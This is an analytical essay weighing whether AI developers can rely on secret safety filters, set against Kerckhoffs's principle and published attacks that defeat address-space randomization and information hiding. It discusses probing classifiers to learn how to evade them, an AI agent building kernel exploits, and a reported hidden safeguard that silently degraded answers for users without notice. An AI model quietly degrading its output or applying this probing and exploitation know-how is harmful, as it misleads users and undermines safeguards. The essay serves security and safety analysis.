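# Kerckhoffs's principle and secret AI safety filters, compared with address-space randomization

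## Kerckhoffs's principle and the argument against secret filters

Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule of security engineering that dates from 1883, is that a system must stay secure even when an attacker knows its whole design, as long as one replaceable secret, the key, stays hidden. Cryptographers build ciphers to this standard, and the rest of computer security has largely adopted it. AI developers depart from it by keeping secret much of how their language models' safety filters work. These filters block dangerous requests and answers.

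Critics of secret filters can point to address space layout randomization (ASLR), in which an operating system loads a program's parts at random memory addresses so that an attacker does not know where they are. ASLR fails once an attacker gets the running program to reveal an address. A safety filter also responds to anyone who queries it, even thousands of times, and those responses may reveal its secret too. How much a filter can rely on secrecy depends on how closely the comparison holds.

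The answer matters because developers now rely on their filters when deciding to release models. The AI company Anthropic put its model Claude Fable 5 on general release in June 2026 because it had grown more confident in its guardrails, its head of product management told Fortune (2026). According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the model could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they could not find anywhere else. In cybersecurity, Anthropic rates the sister model Claude Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. It says that, because of its safeguards, Fable 5 offers attackers no such unique capability. A technique for getting past the filter then prompted US export controls, and Anthropic temporarily suspended access. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are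 Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 was back by 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

### What a safety filter is

A safety filter is a classifier that reads a model's inputs, outputs or internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) and blocks what it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's filters are smaller AI systems that run alongside the main model. For the Fable 5 biology filter, staff wrote rules about which content is in scope, produced training data from those rules and trained the classifier on the data. This doesn't change the main model, and Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes such filters as a barrier with no direct influence on the model's behaviour. Models also decline some requests themselves, and an Anthropic guide for developers distinguishes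 these refusals from a classifier's block.

Developers can use an input filter, which checks the request, an output filter, which checks the answer as the model produces it, or both. An input filter can miss a request whose harm shows only in the answer, and an output filter can miss an answer that looks harmless without the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a classifier that checks the answer together with the request. In the final design, a classifier that reads the model's activations and needs very little compute screens all traffic, and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second stage that needs more. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic.

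What users see when a filter blocks a request varies by product. Anthropic's help page *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* describes an error message, after which the user can rephrase, send feedback or continue with an older model. Fable 5 hands the request to a less capable model and tells the user so. According to Anthropic figures quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of sessions at launch involved no such fallback. Programmers who use the model through its API learn more than ordinary users, because the response includes the category of the classifier that blocked the request. The filters make mistakes often enough for users to notice. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that its writer triggered a downgrade in the model's first days by asking "What is protein?"

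Anthropic also launched Fable 5 with one safeguard that gave users no notice. When someone asked for help with training frontier language models, the system lowered the quality of the answer. (WinBuzzer (2026) describes the target as suspected distillation, the copying of a model by training another on its answers.) Researchers objected that hidden degradation could distort their evaluations, and within days Anthropic apologized and switched to a visible fallback. However, WinBuzzer noted that a visible safeguard may be easier to probe.

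### Kerckhoffs's rule and Shannon's

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, distinguished two kinds of cipher in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883): a code for a brief exchange between a few people, and a system that must serve many commanders for an unlimited time. He listed six requirements for the long-lived system. Three concern convenience: it must suit the telegraph, which the army used to send orders, one person must be able to carry and work it, and it must be easy to use. The other three concern security. An enemy must be unable to decipher the messages in practice, even if doing so is mathematically possible. The system must not require secrecy, and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it at will.

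Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to refer to the material part of the system, such as the tables, dictionaries and machines people need to use it, rather than the key. He argued that too many people hold these materials and that any military engagement can compromise them, even without treason by a clerk. For that reason alone, he condemned the code dictionary that the French army was then using. His own history of the subject includes an example from Napoleon's war in Spain, when a Spaniard stole the French general Suchet's cipher and used it to help his compatriots retake Mequinenza and Lerida.

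The American mathematician Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), gave the rule a mathematical form. Write *M* for the message, *E* for the enciphered text and *i* for the key. Then

*E* = *T*ᵢ*M*,

where *T*ᵢ is the transformation that key *i* selects. The "system" is the whole family of transformations *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₘ, together with the probability of choosing each one. Shannon assumed that the enemy "knows the system being used", meaning the entire family and all the probabilities. The rightful reader then has exactly one advantage over the enemy, which is to know which *i* the sender chose. If the family has only one member, the enemy simply reverses it, and there is no secrecy at all.

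Shannon expected the objection that real codebreakers often do not know the system. He replied that assuming they do is pessimistic and therefore safe, and that it is realistic in the long run because a designer must expect the enemy to find out the system eventually. He also replied that ignorance of the design can count as part of the key. For example, a codebreaker who cannot tell which of three types of cipher an enemy used can give each type a probability and treat the choice of type as the first part of the key.

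By this measure, hiding the design can add very little uncertainty. If the three types are equally likely, the codebreaker's uncertainty about the type is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A randomly scrambled alphabet, one of 26! possible arrangements, adds about 88 bits.

### Why the key is the better secret

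A good key is short, random and independent of the design, so knowing how the designers think does not help anyone guess it. It is also easy to replace. Petitcolas (2023) concludes in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* that any secret is a potential point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and make them easy to change.

Designs do badly on each count. Engineers choose a design for reasons that an outsider who understands the problem can often work out. Many people have to know the design to build and maintain the system. If the design leaks, the owner has to make a different system. Anthropic's revision of its biology filter gives some idea of the effort. Staff spent several weeks rewriting the rules, consulting internal and external experts, preparing new training data, retraining the classifier and checking the result. They were trying to reduce false alarms rather than recover from a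 leak, and an emergency change might go faster, but it would still be a different kind of job from drawing a new random number.

Kerckhoffs did not think replaceable keys were enough on their own, though. Some of his contemporaries held that a weak cipher would do for the army, since orders are out of date within three or four hours and the correspondents could always change the key. He answered that some messages stay sensitive for much longer, and that an enemy who has broken a key can immediately read every later message written with it. He wrote that the ability to change keys was essential but also a deceptive advantage, and that it would be wrong to count on it through the upheavals of a long campaign. The same worry applies to a filter, because whoever finds a way past it can keep using that method until somebody notices and changes the filter.

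### Three claims behind one slogan

Engineers often shorten the principle to "no security through obscurity", as Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, remark. The slogan runs together three claims that need separate support:

- Designers should assume that attackers know the design.
- Hiding the design adds nothing to security.
- Designers should publish the design.

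In Petitcolas's definition of Kerckhoffs's principle, everything but the key "should be considered public knowledge". This requires designers to assume that attackers know the design, but it doesn't require them to publish it. For example, an army that follows the principle makes sure its cipher would stay secure if the cipher machine were stolen, but it may still guard the machine.

Hiding a design can add some security, and even defenders of openness say so. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) draw lessons for AI from computer security's experience with transparency. They firmly favor transparency but grant that the intuition behind secrecy is technically correct. If a team builds the best protections it can and then declines to describe them, attackers may find weaknesses harder to locate because they first have to work out how the system functions.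 Hall and colleagues oppose obscurity as the main protection, which they call risky at best and at worst a source of false security. Shannon's arithmetic also gives secrecy a very small benefit of 1.6 bits.

The case for publication depends on how attackers and defenders behave, which no definition of a secure system can settle. *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous* (Bellovin and Bush, 2002), a draft for the engineers who set internet standards, argues that hiding vulnerabilities makes repair less likely and exploitation more likely. Attackers gain status by sharing what they find, so word spreads quickly among them, while professionals who stay silent keep other defenders from fixing the problem. In the paper's example, attackers knew about a weakness in the domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses, long before most defenders did. The silence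 probably delayed the development of cryptographic protection. This evidence concerns flaws, however, and an owner can keep a design private while fixing the flaws that outsiders report. Bellovin and Bush also endorse giving the manufacturer a short early warning.

Kerckhoffs also favoured openness, and said the army should accept only a method that its schools could teach publicly and its neighbours could copy. But he had a separate reason, because he thought officers who had studied codebreaking would avoid the mistakes that reveal keys.

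Publishing the details of a filter can make it less effective, whereas a cipher works just as well after everyone has read its specification. A filter measures how dangerous a text looks, and people who know exactly what it measures can write to suit the measure. Hall and colleagues discuss this problem under Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, and they list the "guardrails" that developers add to a finished model as one place where such metrics appear. They know of no good analogue in security research for a system that becomes less useful simply because its details are public. They still see important benefits in disclosing metrics, because a description of an AI system that omits them is seriously incomplete.

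### The argument in five premises

The case against relying on secret filters, stated in full, runs as follows.

1. Layout randomization protects a program by means of a secret, and it fails when the secret leaks.
2. Hiding the secret more deeply does not help while attackers can query the system that uses it.
3. A secret filter protects a model in the same way.
4. The filter's replies give users what they need to defeat it.
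5. Defenders cannot detect the probing or replace the secret in time.

Therefore nobody should count on a filter's secrecy.

The conclusion rules out a safety case that would fail if an outsider learned the filter's design. A developer could accept this, build a filter that holds up against people who know how it works, and still publish nothing, for the reason that Hall and colleagues concede.

A long record of published attacks supports the statements about randomization, but the similarity between a random address and a trained classifier is much less certain. An address is a single number, so an attacker who learns it has the whole secret. A filter's secret is spread over its rules, its training data and the classifier itself, and a reply that reveals only whether the filter blocked something carries at most one bit of information. But an attacker may not need the whole secret, because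 one input that the filter wrongly accepts may be enough.

The premise about detection and replacement is that defenders can neither spot probing early nor change the filter quickly. If they can spot it early, they can cut off the account before the attacker learns much. If they can change the filter quickly, what the attacker learned goes out of date. Either ability would preserve much of the value of secrecy, even if the argument's other premises were true.

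Layout randomization obeys Kerckhoffs's principle, so its history cannot serve as a warning about what happens to engineers who ignore the principle. Anyone can read how the major operating systems implement randomization. The only secret is the offset, the distance by which the system shifts a program's parts in memory. The offset is short, random, independent of the design and easy to replace, which makes it a key in the full sense. The defence still fails, because the running program has to use the offset, and a flaw can let an attacker read an address that contains it.

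A system that follows Kerckhoffs's principle depends only on the secrecy of its key, but the key may not stay secret as the system is used. Shannon showed that a codebreaker's uncertainty about the key never grows as more enciphered text comes in. He estimated that for a scrambled alphabet, about 30 letters of ordinary English are enough, in principle, to leave a single solution. That figure assumes unlimited time for analysis, and many ciphers stay safe well past such a point because solving them takes too much work. Address-space randomization lacks this protection, because an attacker with one leaked address and a copy of the program can find the offset by subtraction.

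A developer cannot answer the critics just by adding a random key to the filter, since address-space randomization had a key and it was not enough. But the critics also have to do more than point out that a filter has no key. They have to show that its ordinary replies reveal enough to defeat it, as one address does for a randomized program.

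## How layout randomization works and how its secret leaks

### Why an attacker needs addresses

A running program's memory is a long row of bytes, each with a numbered address. The program's code occupies one stretch of the row, and its data occupies others. Libraries, which are collections of functions that many programs share, have their own stretches. When one function calls another, the program stores the address where it should resume afterwards. It usually keeps this return address near the called function's data.

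That closeness makes a buffer overflow dangerous. A program with this flaw copies more data into a buffer than the buffer can hold, and the excess overwrites whatever is stored next to it. If the excess reaches the return address, whoever sent the data can choose which code the processor runs next.

Attackers used to send their own code along with the excess data and direct the processor to it. System designers responded by making each part of memory either writable or executable but never both, so the processor would not run anything that arrived as data. Attackers then turned to code that the program already contained. *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (Shacham, Page and colleagues, 2004) describes the standard C library as an attractive target, because every Unix program loads it and it contains the functions programs use to request services from the operating system.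 To run one of those functions, the attacker must supply its exact address.

Without randomization, the address is easy to find. Every machine that runs the same version of a program lays it out in the same way, so an attacker can install a copy, look up the address there and use it everywhere. Layout randomization takes this shortcut away. When the operating system starts a program, it shifts each region of memory by a random offset, so that

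address of a function = usual start of its region + random offset + distance of the function from the start.

An attacker with a copy of the program can work out everything on the right-hand side except the offset. If the attacker uses the wrong offset, the processor usually jumps to an address where there is no code, and the program crashes.

PaX, the Linux security extension that Shacham and colleagues attacked, shifted three regions of memory separately. Addresses on those machines had 32 bits, but only 16 were random in the region that held the libraries, which allowed 65,536 possible offsets. The system hands out memory in pages of 4,096 (2¹²) bytes, so shifting a region by whole pages leaves the last 12 bits of every address unchanged. PaX also kept the first four bits fixed, because changing them would have left less room for large blocks of memory.

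### How long guessing takes

Suppose that the offset has *n* random bits and stays the same throughout an attack. The attacker can work through the 2ⁿ possible offsets without ever repeating one. The right offset is equally likely to be anywhere in that list, so the average number of tries is

(2ⁿ + 1) / 2 ≈ 2ⁿ⁻¹.

For 16 bits, that comes to 32,768.

Shacham and colleagues tested this on Apache, a widely used web server. The version they used had no known overflow, so they added one modelled on a flaw in an Oracle module for Apache. Apache handles requests in child processes that all inherit their parent's layout, and when a child crashes, the parent starts another with the same layout. Each wrong guess therefore cost the server only one child process, and it ruled out one offset for good. A right guess made the connection hang for a while instead of closing at once, so the attacker could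 recognize it. In ten trials the attack took 216 seconds on average, with a range from 29 to 810 seconds. Shacham and colleagues concluded that on 32-bit machines the only benefit of randomization was to slow down worms a little. (Worms are programs that spread by attacking one machine from another.)

The paper drew an objection the same month from Brad, a developer at grsecurity, a project that hardens Linux. *Re: On the Effectiveness of Address Space Randomization* (Eren, 2004) quotes his message, which accused the researchers of setting up "optimum, unrealistic conditions". They seemed to have attacked over a local network, where connections are about a hundred times faster than over the internet. Their Apache server allowed 150 simultaneous connections, which he said other server programs would not. Because of what Apache happened to have in memory, they also didn't have to guess the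 24 additional random bits that hid the stack, where return addresses are stored.

Even if a slower network made the whole attack take a hundred times as long, it would finish in six hours, so 16-bit randomization would still be too weak. Extra random bits would slow the attack much more. Shacham and colleagues say that a traditional attack would face 40 random bits, 24 more than in their experiment, if it had to guess both offsets together, and 25 if it could guess them one at a time. At the speed of their experiment, 25 bits would take about 31 hours and 40 bits about 115 years. The experiment therefore shows that 16 bits are far too few, but not that every flaw leaves an attacker only 16 bits to guess.

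Machines with 64-bit addresses have room for a longer offset. On 64-bit Linux, the offset for the libraries' region is 28 bits long, according to *Poking Holes in Information Hiding* (Oikonomopoulos et al., 2016). That is 12 bits more than PaX had, so an attacker needs 2¹² = 4,096 times as many tries, and an attack that took 216 seconds would take about ten days. An attacker might accept that delay for a valuable target, but the server would crash about 134 million times during the attack. The paper reports that security engineers no longer consider guessing an offset this long practical.

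### What one leaked address gives away

A longer offset does not help against a leak. Take a library in which, according to the attacker's own copy, one function begins 61,440 bytes after the start and another begins 250,000 bytes after it. The numbers here are invented. On the target machine, a flaw reveals that the function at 61,440 bytes has the address 7,340,093,440. The attacker subtracts to find where the library starts:

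7,340,093,440 − 61,440 = 7,340,032,000.

Adding 250,000 gives the address of the other function, 7,340,282,000, and the same method gives the address of everything else in the library. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of random bits, so it would work as quickly against a 280-bit offset as against a 28-bit one.

Running programs store many addresses that can leak, including return addresses and other pointers. A flaw that lets an outsider read these values is called a memory disclosure. In 2004, Shacham and colleagues recognized this danger but thought it was limited, because only some overflows can be turned into leaks and a remote attacker must also get the leaked value back over the network. In 2016, Oikonomopoulos and colleagues described disclosure flaws as abundant and wrote that layout randomization was "no longer a strong defense in itself".

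A leaked address does no damage on its own. The attacker still needs an overflow or some other way to corrupt memory, just as they would if the program had no randomization. Layout randomization fails when its secret leaks in the sense that the leak cancels the protection randomization added, but the program's other defences stay as they were.

A leak from one region of memory can also expose its neighbours. *The Illusion of Randomness* (Binosi, Barzasi and colleagues, 2024) measured how uncertain one region's position remains once an attacker knows another's. On Linux, the positions of the program's code and its heap, which holds data the program creates as it runs, each have about 28.8 random bits. But the system places the heap a limited random distance after the code, so an attacker who knows the heap's position has only about 13 bits left to guess. At 300 tries a second, that shortens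 the search for the code from about 18 days to 27 seconds.

Ordinary randomization moves a library as a block, so the distances inside it stay the same and one leaked address reveals the rest. Researchers designed finer-grained schemes that also rearrange the library's contents, so that a leaked address reveals less. Some shuffle functions or smaller blocks of code, some replace instructions with equivalent ones, and one moves every instruction separately.

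Snow, Monrose and colleagues argued in *Just-In-Time Code Reuse* (2013) that these schemes relied on the assumption that an attacker could read memory only once. In practice, an attacker can often use the same disclosure flaw repeatedly. A page of code also contains the addresses of functions it calls elsewhere, so reading one page shows where to read next. An attacker who starts with a single address can therefore map much of the program, however the scheme has rearranged it, and look for useful code during the attack instead of preparing a list beforehand.

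Their test attack on Internet Explorer 8 took 22.5 seconds and found the code it needed within 50 pages. Against Internet Explorer 10, for which they wrote a deliberately flawed plugin, the attack took 2.3 seconds with fast reads and 15.4 seconds with slow ones. To check that success did not depend on a lucky starting point, they also ran the search on a stored copy of Internet Explorer's memory, starting once from each of 7,398 pages of code. The search found enough code to build an attack in 78% of these runs.

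Evidence against the finer-grained schemes themselves is weaker. Snow and colleagues applied one published scheme, which rewrites code within small blocks, to several applications, but the applications then failed to run. They instead compared stored copies of 52 libraries with and without the rewriting, and found slightly more code an attacker could use in the rewritten versions. They also concede that their prototype recognized some functions by fixed patterns, so a scheme that altered those patterns could have defeated it, although they expected looser matching to solve this. Their argument that shuffling increases how much an attacker has to read, but helps little if reading is easy and unlimited, doesn't depend on these details.

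### Learning a secret from crashes

An attacker may not need to read memory. In *Hacking Blind*, Bittau, Belay and colleagues (2014) used only one bit of information from each request, whether the server crashed. Shacham and colleagues had also relied on the server's behaviour, but each of their guesses tested the whole offset. Bittau and colleagues generalized a known technique for testing a secret one byte at a time.

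An eight-byte secret has 2⁶⁴ possible values, about 18 billion billion. If each guess has to be right in all eight bytes before the attacker sees any difference, the search is hopeless. If the attacker can test one byte while the other seven stay correct, each byte takes at most 256 tries, because a byte has only 256 possible values. After eight bytes the total is at most

8 × 256 = 2,048 tries,

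and about half that on average. A thief gains in the same way from a combination lock that clicks whenever one wheel is in the right place. With four wheels of ten digits, the thief needs at most 40 turns instead of 10,000 combinations.

The technique works on servers that replace a crashed process with one that has the same secrets, as Apache did in the 2004 experiment. For the 28 random bits of 64-bit Linux, Bittau and colleagues compare an average of 2²⁷ ordinary guesses, about 134 million, with 640 requests. Some of an address's eight bytes are predictable, which leaves about five to find at an average of 128 tries each. At the 2004 pace, the ordinary guesses would take ten days and the 640 requests a few seconds. The attack is faster because the server's behaviour confirms parts of a guess, even though the offset is just as random as before. The length of a secret is therefore a poor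 guide to its safety unless one also knows how small a part of it an attacker can test at a time.

Bittau and colleagues then built complete attacks on three servers. The attack on a program that a colleague had written for the test took 1,950 requests and five minutes. The attack on the MySQL database took 3,851 requests and lasted 20 minutes, mostly because MySQL was slow to restart after each crash. The attack on the nginx web server took 2,401 requests and one minute.

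The colleague's program bears directly on Kerckhoffs's principle because the colleague had kept both its source code and the finished program secret. The attackers therefore had no copy in which to look up the distances that the subtraction above requires. By watching for crashes, they learned enough about the server's memory to make the server send them the program. Keeping the design secret had added a layer of protection, but the same crashes that exposed the random offset also exposed the design. Bittau and colleagues conclude that withholding a program from attackers, or deliberately altering it, may not be an effective countermeasure.

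They tried the method only on simple overflows, and it requires an attacker who can overwrite memory one byte at a time and reach the same machine after every crash. The attack can fail if a system spreads requests over many machines, or if a server draws a new layout after each crash, which makes what the attacker has learned useless. MySQL did restart with a new layout, and the attack succeeded only because the main program stayed at a fixed address, as many Linux programs did at the time, and because that particular flaw let the attackers avoid another random secret.

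### Where the defence stands

Twenty years after Shacham and colleagues' experiment, Binosi and colleagues measured how random the layouts of desktop systems were. They collected millions of memory addresses and restarted some machines thousands of times, because Windows and macOS choose certain positions only when the computer starts. The table gives their estimates for program code and libraries, the regions attackers most often want. The times assume 2ⁿ tries for n bits of randomness, at 300 tries a second, which they consider realistic.

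| System | Region | Random bits | Time for 2ⁿ tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux (kernel 6.4.9) | Program code | 28.8 | 18 days |
| Linux (kernel 6.4.9) | Libraries over 2 MB | 19.0 | 30 minutes |
| Windows 11 | Libraries | 19.0 | 28 minutes |
| Windows 11 | Program code | 17.0 | 7 minutes |
| macOS (Apple M1) | Libraries | 15.6 | 3 minutes |
| macOS (Apple M1) | Program code | 11.6 | 10 seconds |

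On Windows and macOS, the most important regions had about as little randomness as PaX gave 32-bit machines in 2004, or even less. These times assume that the program restarts after every crash and that nobody intervenes. But a local attacker, who can already run a program on the computer, may not have to guess where the libraries are. The system shares their positions between programs until the computer restarts, so the attacker can find them by looking at their own program.

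Linux kernel version 5.17 gave library addresses 28.8 random bits. A change in version 5.18 that made memory handling faster also made the system place large libraries, including the standard C library, at multiples of two megabytes, which removed nearly ten of those bits. To demonstrate the effect, Binosi and colleagues exploited a 2021 flaw in sudo, the Linux program that lets users run commands as administrator. Over 500 runs, their attack took an average of 555,765 tries and about 33 minutes. With eight copies running in parallel, one succeeded after about four minutes. The average number of tries is close to the full 2¹⁹ = 524,288 possibilities, rather than half of them, because Linux draws a new layout each time a program starts, so a wrong guess doesn't eliminate any possibilities for the next try.

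These measurements show that the key is too short on some systems and that a change made for speed shortened it on another. Vendors could fix this without keeping the design secret. Binosi and colleagues recommend at least 24 bits for important regions and preferably more than 30. They also suggest giving each region its own part of memory so that a leak from one reveals less about the others.

The kernel, the core of the operating system, also has a random position. Linux can place it in any of 512 slots, which amounts to nine random bits. Guessing is risky even with so few slots, because a wrong guess inside the kernel can crash the whole machine. *Demoting Security via Exploitation of Cache Demote Operation* (2025) describes a side channel that makes guessing unnecessary. One processor operation runs faster on the slot that holds the kernel than on the empty ones, so an attacker can find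 the kernel by timing that operation. On Ubuntu 24.04, a common version of Linux, this worked 99.8% of the time and took 2.49 milliseconds on average. The attacker must already be running code on the machine, and the processor must support a recent Intel instruction. The attack doesn't crash anything or require a kernel flaw that reveals memory.

Even so, an attacker usually has to take an extra step to learn an address. *Harvest Season for SLUB* (2026), which builds an attack on the Linux kernel from a flaw in how it handles input and output, still includes a separate stage for leaking the kernel's position. Requiring this extra step is the main thing layout randomization still achieves on well-configured systems. A flaw that only lets an attacker overwrite memory is often not enough. The attacker may need a second flaw to learn where things are, though sometimes the original flaw can also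 be used for this, as in Snow and colleagues' attack on Internet Explorer 8, where one overflow let them both read memory and take control.

AI systems may make the extra step of finding an address leak easier. *Aftershock* (2026) describes an AI agent that turns known bugs in the Linux kernel into working attacks on Android phones. It treats the kernel's randomization on Google's Pixel phones as already bypassed, so a single flaw that allows writing to memory can be enough to take over the device. In several of the attacks, the agent did not look for an address leak first, and learned the addresses it needed only after disabling other protections. If models as skilled as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 make a second flaw easy to find, randomization will stop fewer attackers, although defenders can use the same models to find and repair leaks.

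Some other defences still use layout randomization. Oikonomopoulos and colleagues describe several that place their most sensitive data at a random address and remove every pointer to it from ordinary memory, so that even an attacker who can read all of that memory will not find the address there.

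## Hidden pointers and hidden memory regions

Several research groups tried to protect layout randomization from leaks by keeping useful addresses out of memory that an attacker could read. Most assumed an attacker who could read and write ordinary memory at will. Their results bear on the argument's second premise, that hiding a secret more deeply does not help while attackers can query the system that uses it.

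### Three ways to hide an address

PointGuard, a defence from 2003, scrambles the pointers themselves. As Rudd, Skowyra and colleagues (2017), in *Address-Oblivious Code Reuse*, describe it, the program masks every pointer in memory by combining it with a secret key through XOR. This operation compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If *p* is the pointer and *k* the key, the program stores

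*c* = *p* ⊕ *k*,

and gets the pointer back by applying the key again, because *c* ⊕ *k* = *p*. Someone who reads only *c* can't tell what *p* is. But the same rule also gives *k* = *c* ⊕ *p*, so anyone who knows one real address and sees its masked form has the key to all the others. PointGuard therefore has the same weakness as a random offset.

In *ASLR-Guard*, Lu, Song and colleagues criticize PointGuard for using a single key and never checking that a pointer is intact. If an attacker flips one bit of a masked pointer, the same bit of the real pointer flips too, and the program uses the altered address without warning.

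ASLR-Guard, which Lu and colleagues published in 2015, encodes pointers more carefully and stores most of them apart from ordinary data. It protects every value that an attacker could use to work out where code is, including pointers to data, because a program's data normally lies at a fixed distance from its code. ASLR-Guard removes that fixed distance by moving the code to its own random address. It keeps return addresses on a separate stack and most other code addresses in a "safe vault", and it encrypts any that have to pass through ordinary memory. It slowed a standard set of test programs by less than 1%. However, no barrier protects the vault, so its security depends on keeping its location secret. The system puts the vault at a random address and keeps that address in a processor register, whose contents the program never copies to memory.

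Code-pointer integrity, a defence from 2014, lets attackers learn where code is but tries to stop them from changing the pointers that lead to it. In *Getting The Point(er)*, its designers, Kuznetsov, Szekeres and colleagues, explain that the compiler finds every pointer that leads to code, directly or through other pointers. The program keeps these pointers in a "safe region", along with a record of the memory each one may refer to. Only instructions that check this record may access the region. On 32-bit Intel-type processors, the hardware can keep all other instructions out. Most 64-bit processors lack that feature, so for them the designers offered versions that put the region at an unknown address and store no pointer to it in ordinary memory. Protecting a region only by hiding its address is known as information hiding.

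### The search for the safe region

The designers expected crashes to expose anyone searching for a hidden region. With no pointer to follow, an attacker would have to guess the address, and most of a 64-bit address space is empty, so a wrong guess would usually crash the program. An operator who noticed the crashes could then step in.

In 2015, Evans, Fingeret and colleagues tested this on the nginx web server in *Missing the Point(er)*. They added an overflow similar to one in earlier versions of nginx and attacked the server over a local wired network. They didn't need a flaw that leaked memory, because they could estimate its contents from how long the server took to reply. Their fast attack got past the defence in 6 seconds and caused 13 crashes. They also showed a slower attack that would cause no crashes but take about 98 hours, mostly to make some 110 million timing measurements.

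The search could avoid crashes because the hidden region was enormous. It took up 2⁴² bytes, and a page of memory is 2¹² bytes, so it spanned

2⁴² / 2¹² = 2³⁰ pages.

Linux chose the start of the safe region from only 2²⁸ positions, spaced one page apart. The region was four times as long as the range over which its start could vary, so 2³⁰ − 2²⁸ pages, about 805 million, were inside it wherever it started. An attacker who aimed at one of those pages was certain to hit the region, and then only had to find its edge.

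The region was so large because this version used a simple table with a slot for every place in memory where a pointer might be. This made entries quick to find but left nearly all the slots empty. Evans and colleagues pointed out the irony that researchers had developed code-pointer integrity because randomization was failing, yet this version relied on randomization to protect itself.

Kuznetsov and colleagues replied that the attack worked only on the simplest of their five versions. Their figures for all five are below. "Expected crashes" is the average number of crashes an attacker would cause by guessing at random, and "slowdown" is the average on standard test programs.

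| Version | Protection of the safe region | Random bits | Expected crashes | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware segmentation | Barrier in the processor | None needed | Does not apply | 8.4% |
| Software fault isolation | Barrier made of added instructions | None needed | Does not apply | 13.8% |
| Hash table | Hiding | 16.6 | About 51,000 | 9.7% |
| Two-level lookup table | Hiding | 15 | About 16,000 | 8.9% |
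| Linear table (the one attacked) | Hiding | 5 | 16 | 8.4% |

The number of random bits depends on the size of the table. A 64-bit program has about 2⁴⁷ bytes of address space. A linear table of 2⁴² bytes fits into that space in only 2⁵ = 32 separate places, so an attacker needs 16 guesses on average. A hash table is smaller because it stores only the pointers that exist. The designers estimate that it takes up about 2³⁰·⁴ bytes for a program that uses a gigabyte of memory, 8% of which holds protected pointers. That leaves 47 − 30.4 = 16.6 random bits.

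Evans and colleagues also considered smaller tables. They expected between about 4,000 and 131,000 crashes, depending on the table's size, and slightly more than 16,000 for a typical program. They thought this protection was too weak against an attacker already on the machine, and doubtful for a remote server unless another machine monitored its logs. Kuznetsov and colleagues thought that tens of thousands of similar crashes would be easy to detect automatically. The two groups' estimates for a typical program differ only by a factor of about three, so they disagree mainly about whether anyone would notice the crashes, which neither group measured.

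The designers have a good case that the attack did not break code-pointer integrity as a whole. But only the two versions with a barrier entirely escape the argument about crashes, so the designers' reply also supports the criticism of hiding. Still, the premise that deeper hiding "does not help" is too strong. Switching from the linear table to the hash table would force an attacker to cause about 3,000 times as many crashes, for about one percentage point of extra slowdown.

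### Smaller regions and moving regions

A small hidden region is harder to hit than a huge one, but a program may contain many small ones. *Undermining Information Hiding (And What to do about it)*, by Göktaş, Gawlik and colleagues (2016), tested hidden stacks of between two and eight megabytes, which hold return addresses. If one stack of 2²³ bytes (eight megabytes) lies somewhere in a range of 2⁴⁰ bytes, a random guess hits it about once in 2¹⁷, or 131,000, tries. But a program creates one hidden stack for each thread, a strand of work that runs alongside others, and outsiders can often make it start more threads. With a thousand hidden stacks in the same range, a guess would succeed about once in 131 tries. Göktaş and colleagues used this method to find hidden stacks in the browsers Firefox and Chrome and in the MySQL database within seconds.

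Göktaş and colleagues also found pointers that the designers had missed. The standard Linux libraries keep their own records about threads, and some of those records lead to the hidden stacks. Engineers can remove such pointers one by one, but the researchers knew of no method for checking that none remain.

Oikonomopoulos and colleagues found hidden regions without accessing them. They made a server program repeatedly request large blocks of memory and used the results to work out the sizes of the empty gaps between its regions, which show where a hidden region must be. The technique worked on both 32-bit and 64-bit Linux and needed very few malicious inputs. It had few or no visible side effects, so an operator who watches only for crashes would see little sign of it.

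Some researchers tried to repair hiding rather than abandon it. Göktaş and colleagues proposed a component that checks the first access to each unused page of a hidden region and raises an alarm if the access does not come from the defence's own code. It slowed programs protected by code-pointer integrity by a further 1.4%. In 2021, Wang, Wu and colleagues argued in *Making Information Hiding Effective Again* that hiding needs a location that is hard to guess and a way to detect every attack that makes it easier to guess. Earlier schemes had detected attacks only by the crashes they caused. Their system, SafeHidden, moves the region whenever it detects a suspicious event and leaves a trap at the old address. Some timing attacks need hundreds of measurements of a region that stays at one address, so each move makes the attacker start again.

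Both repairs add a component that watches for access attempts, so the region's safety no longer depends only on keeping its location secret. Wang and colleagues still preferred this to a full barrier because of the slowdown a barrier causes. They cite measurements in which the most efficient hardware barrier of its type slowed one defence by 18.3%. Another hardware barrier slowed code-pointer integrity by only 5.3%. Opening and closing the barrier takes time, and the first defence did so about 9,000 times per millisecond, compared with about 62 times for code-pointer integrity. Hiding therefore still appeals to designers whose programs need the protected data constantly.

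### Using a pointer without learning the address

Rudd and colleagues found a problem in Readactor that better hiding places would not solve. They considered Readactor one of the most complete defences against leaks. It makes a program's code unreadable, so an attacker cannot search it for useful parts. It also replaces every visible pointer to code with a pointer to a "trampoline", a jump instruction in unreadable memory that leads to the real function. The trampolines are in a random order unrelated to the order of the functions, so an attacker who reads all the visible pointers learns nothing about where the functions are.

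However, an attacker who can write to the program's memory doesn't need to know where a function is, because the program calls functions through these replacement pointers and the attacker can reuse them. The attacker can study an ordinary copy of the program to see which function it refers to at a given point, and infer that the replacement pointer in the same position on the target leads to the same function. The attacker can then copy that pointer to a place where the program will use it.

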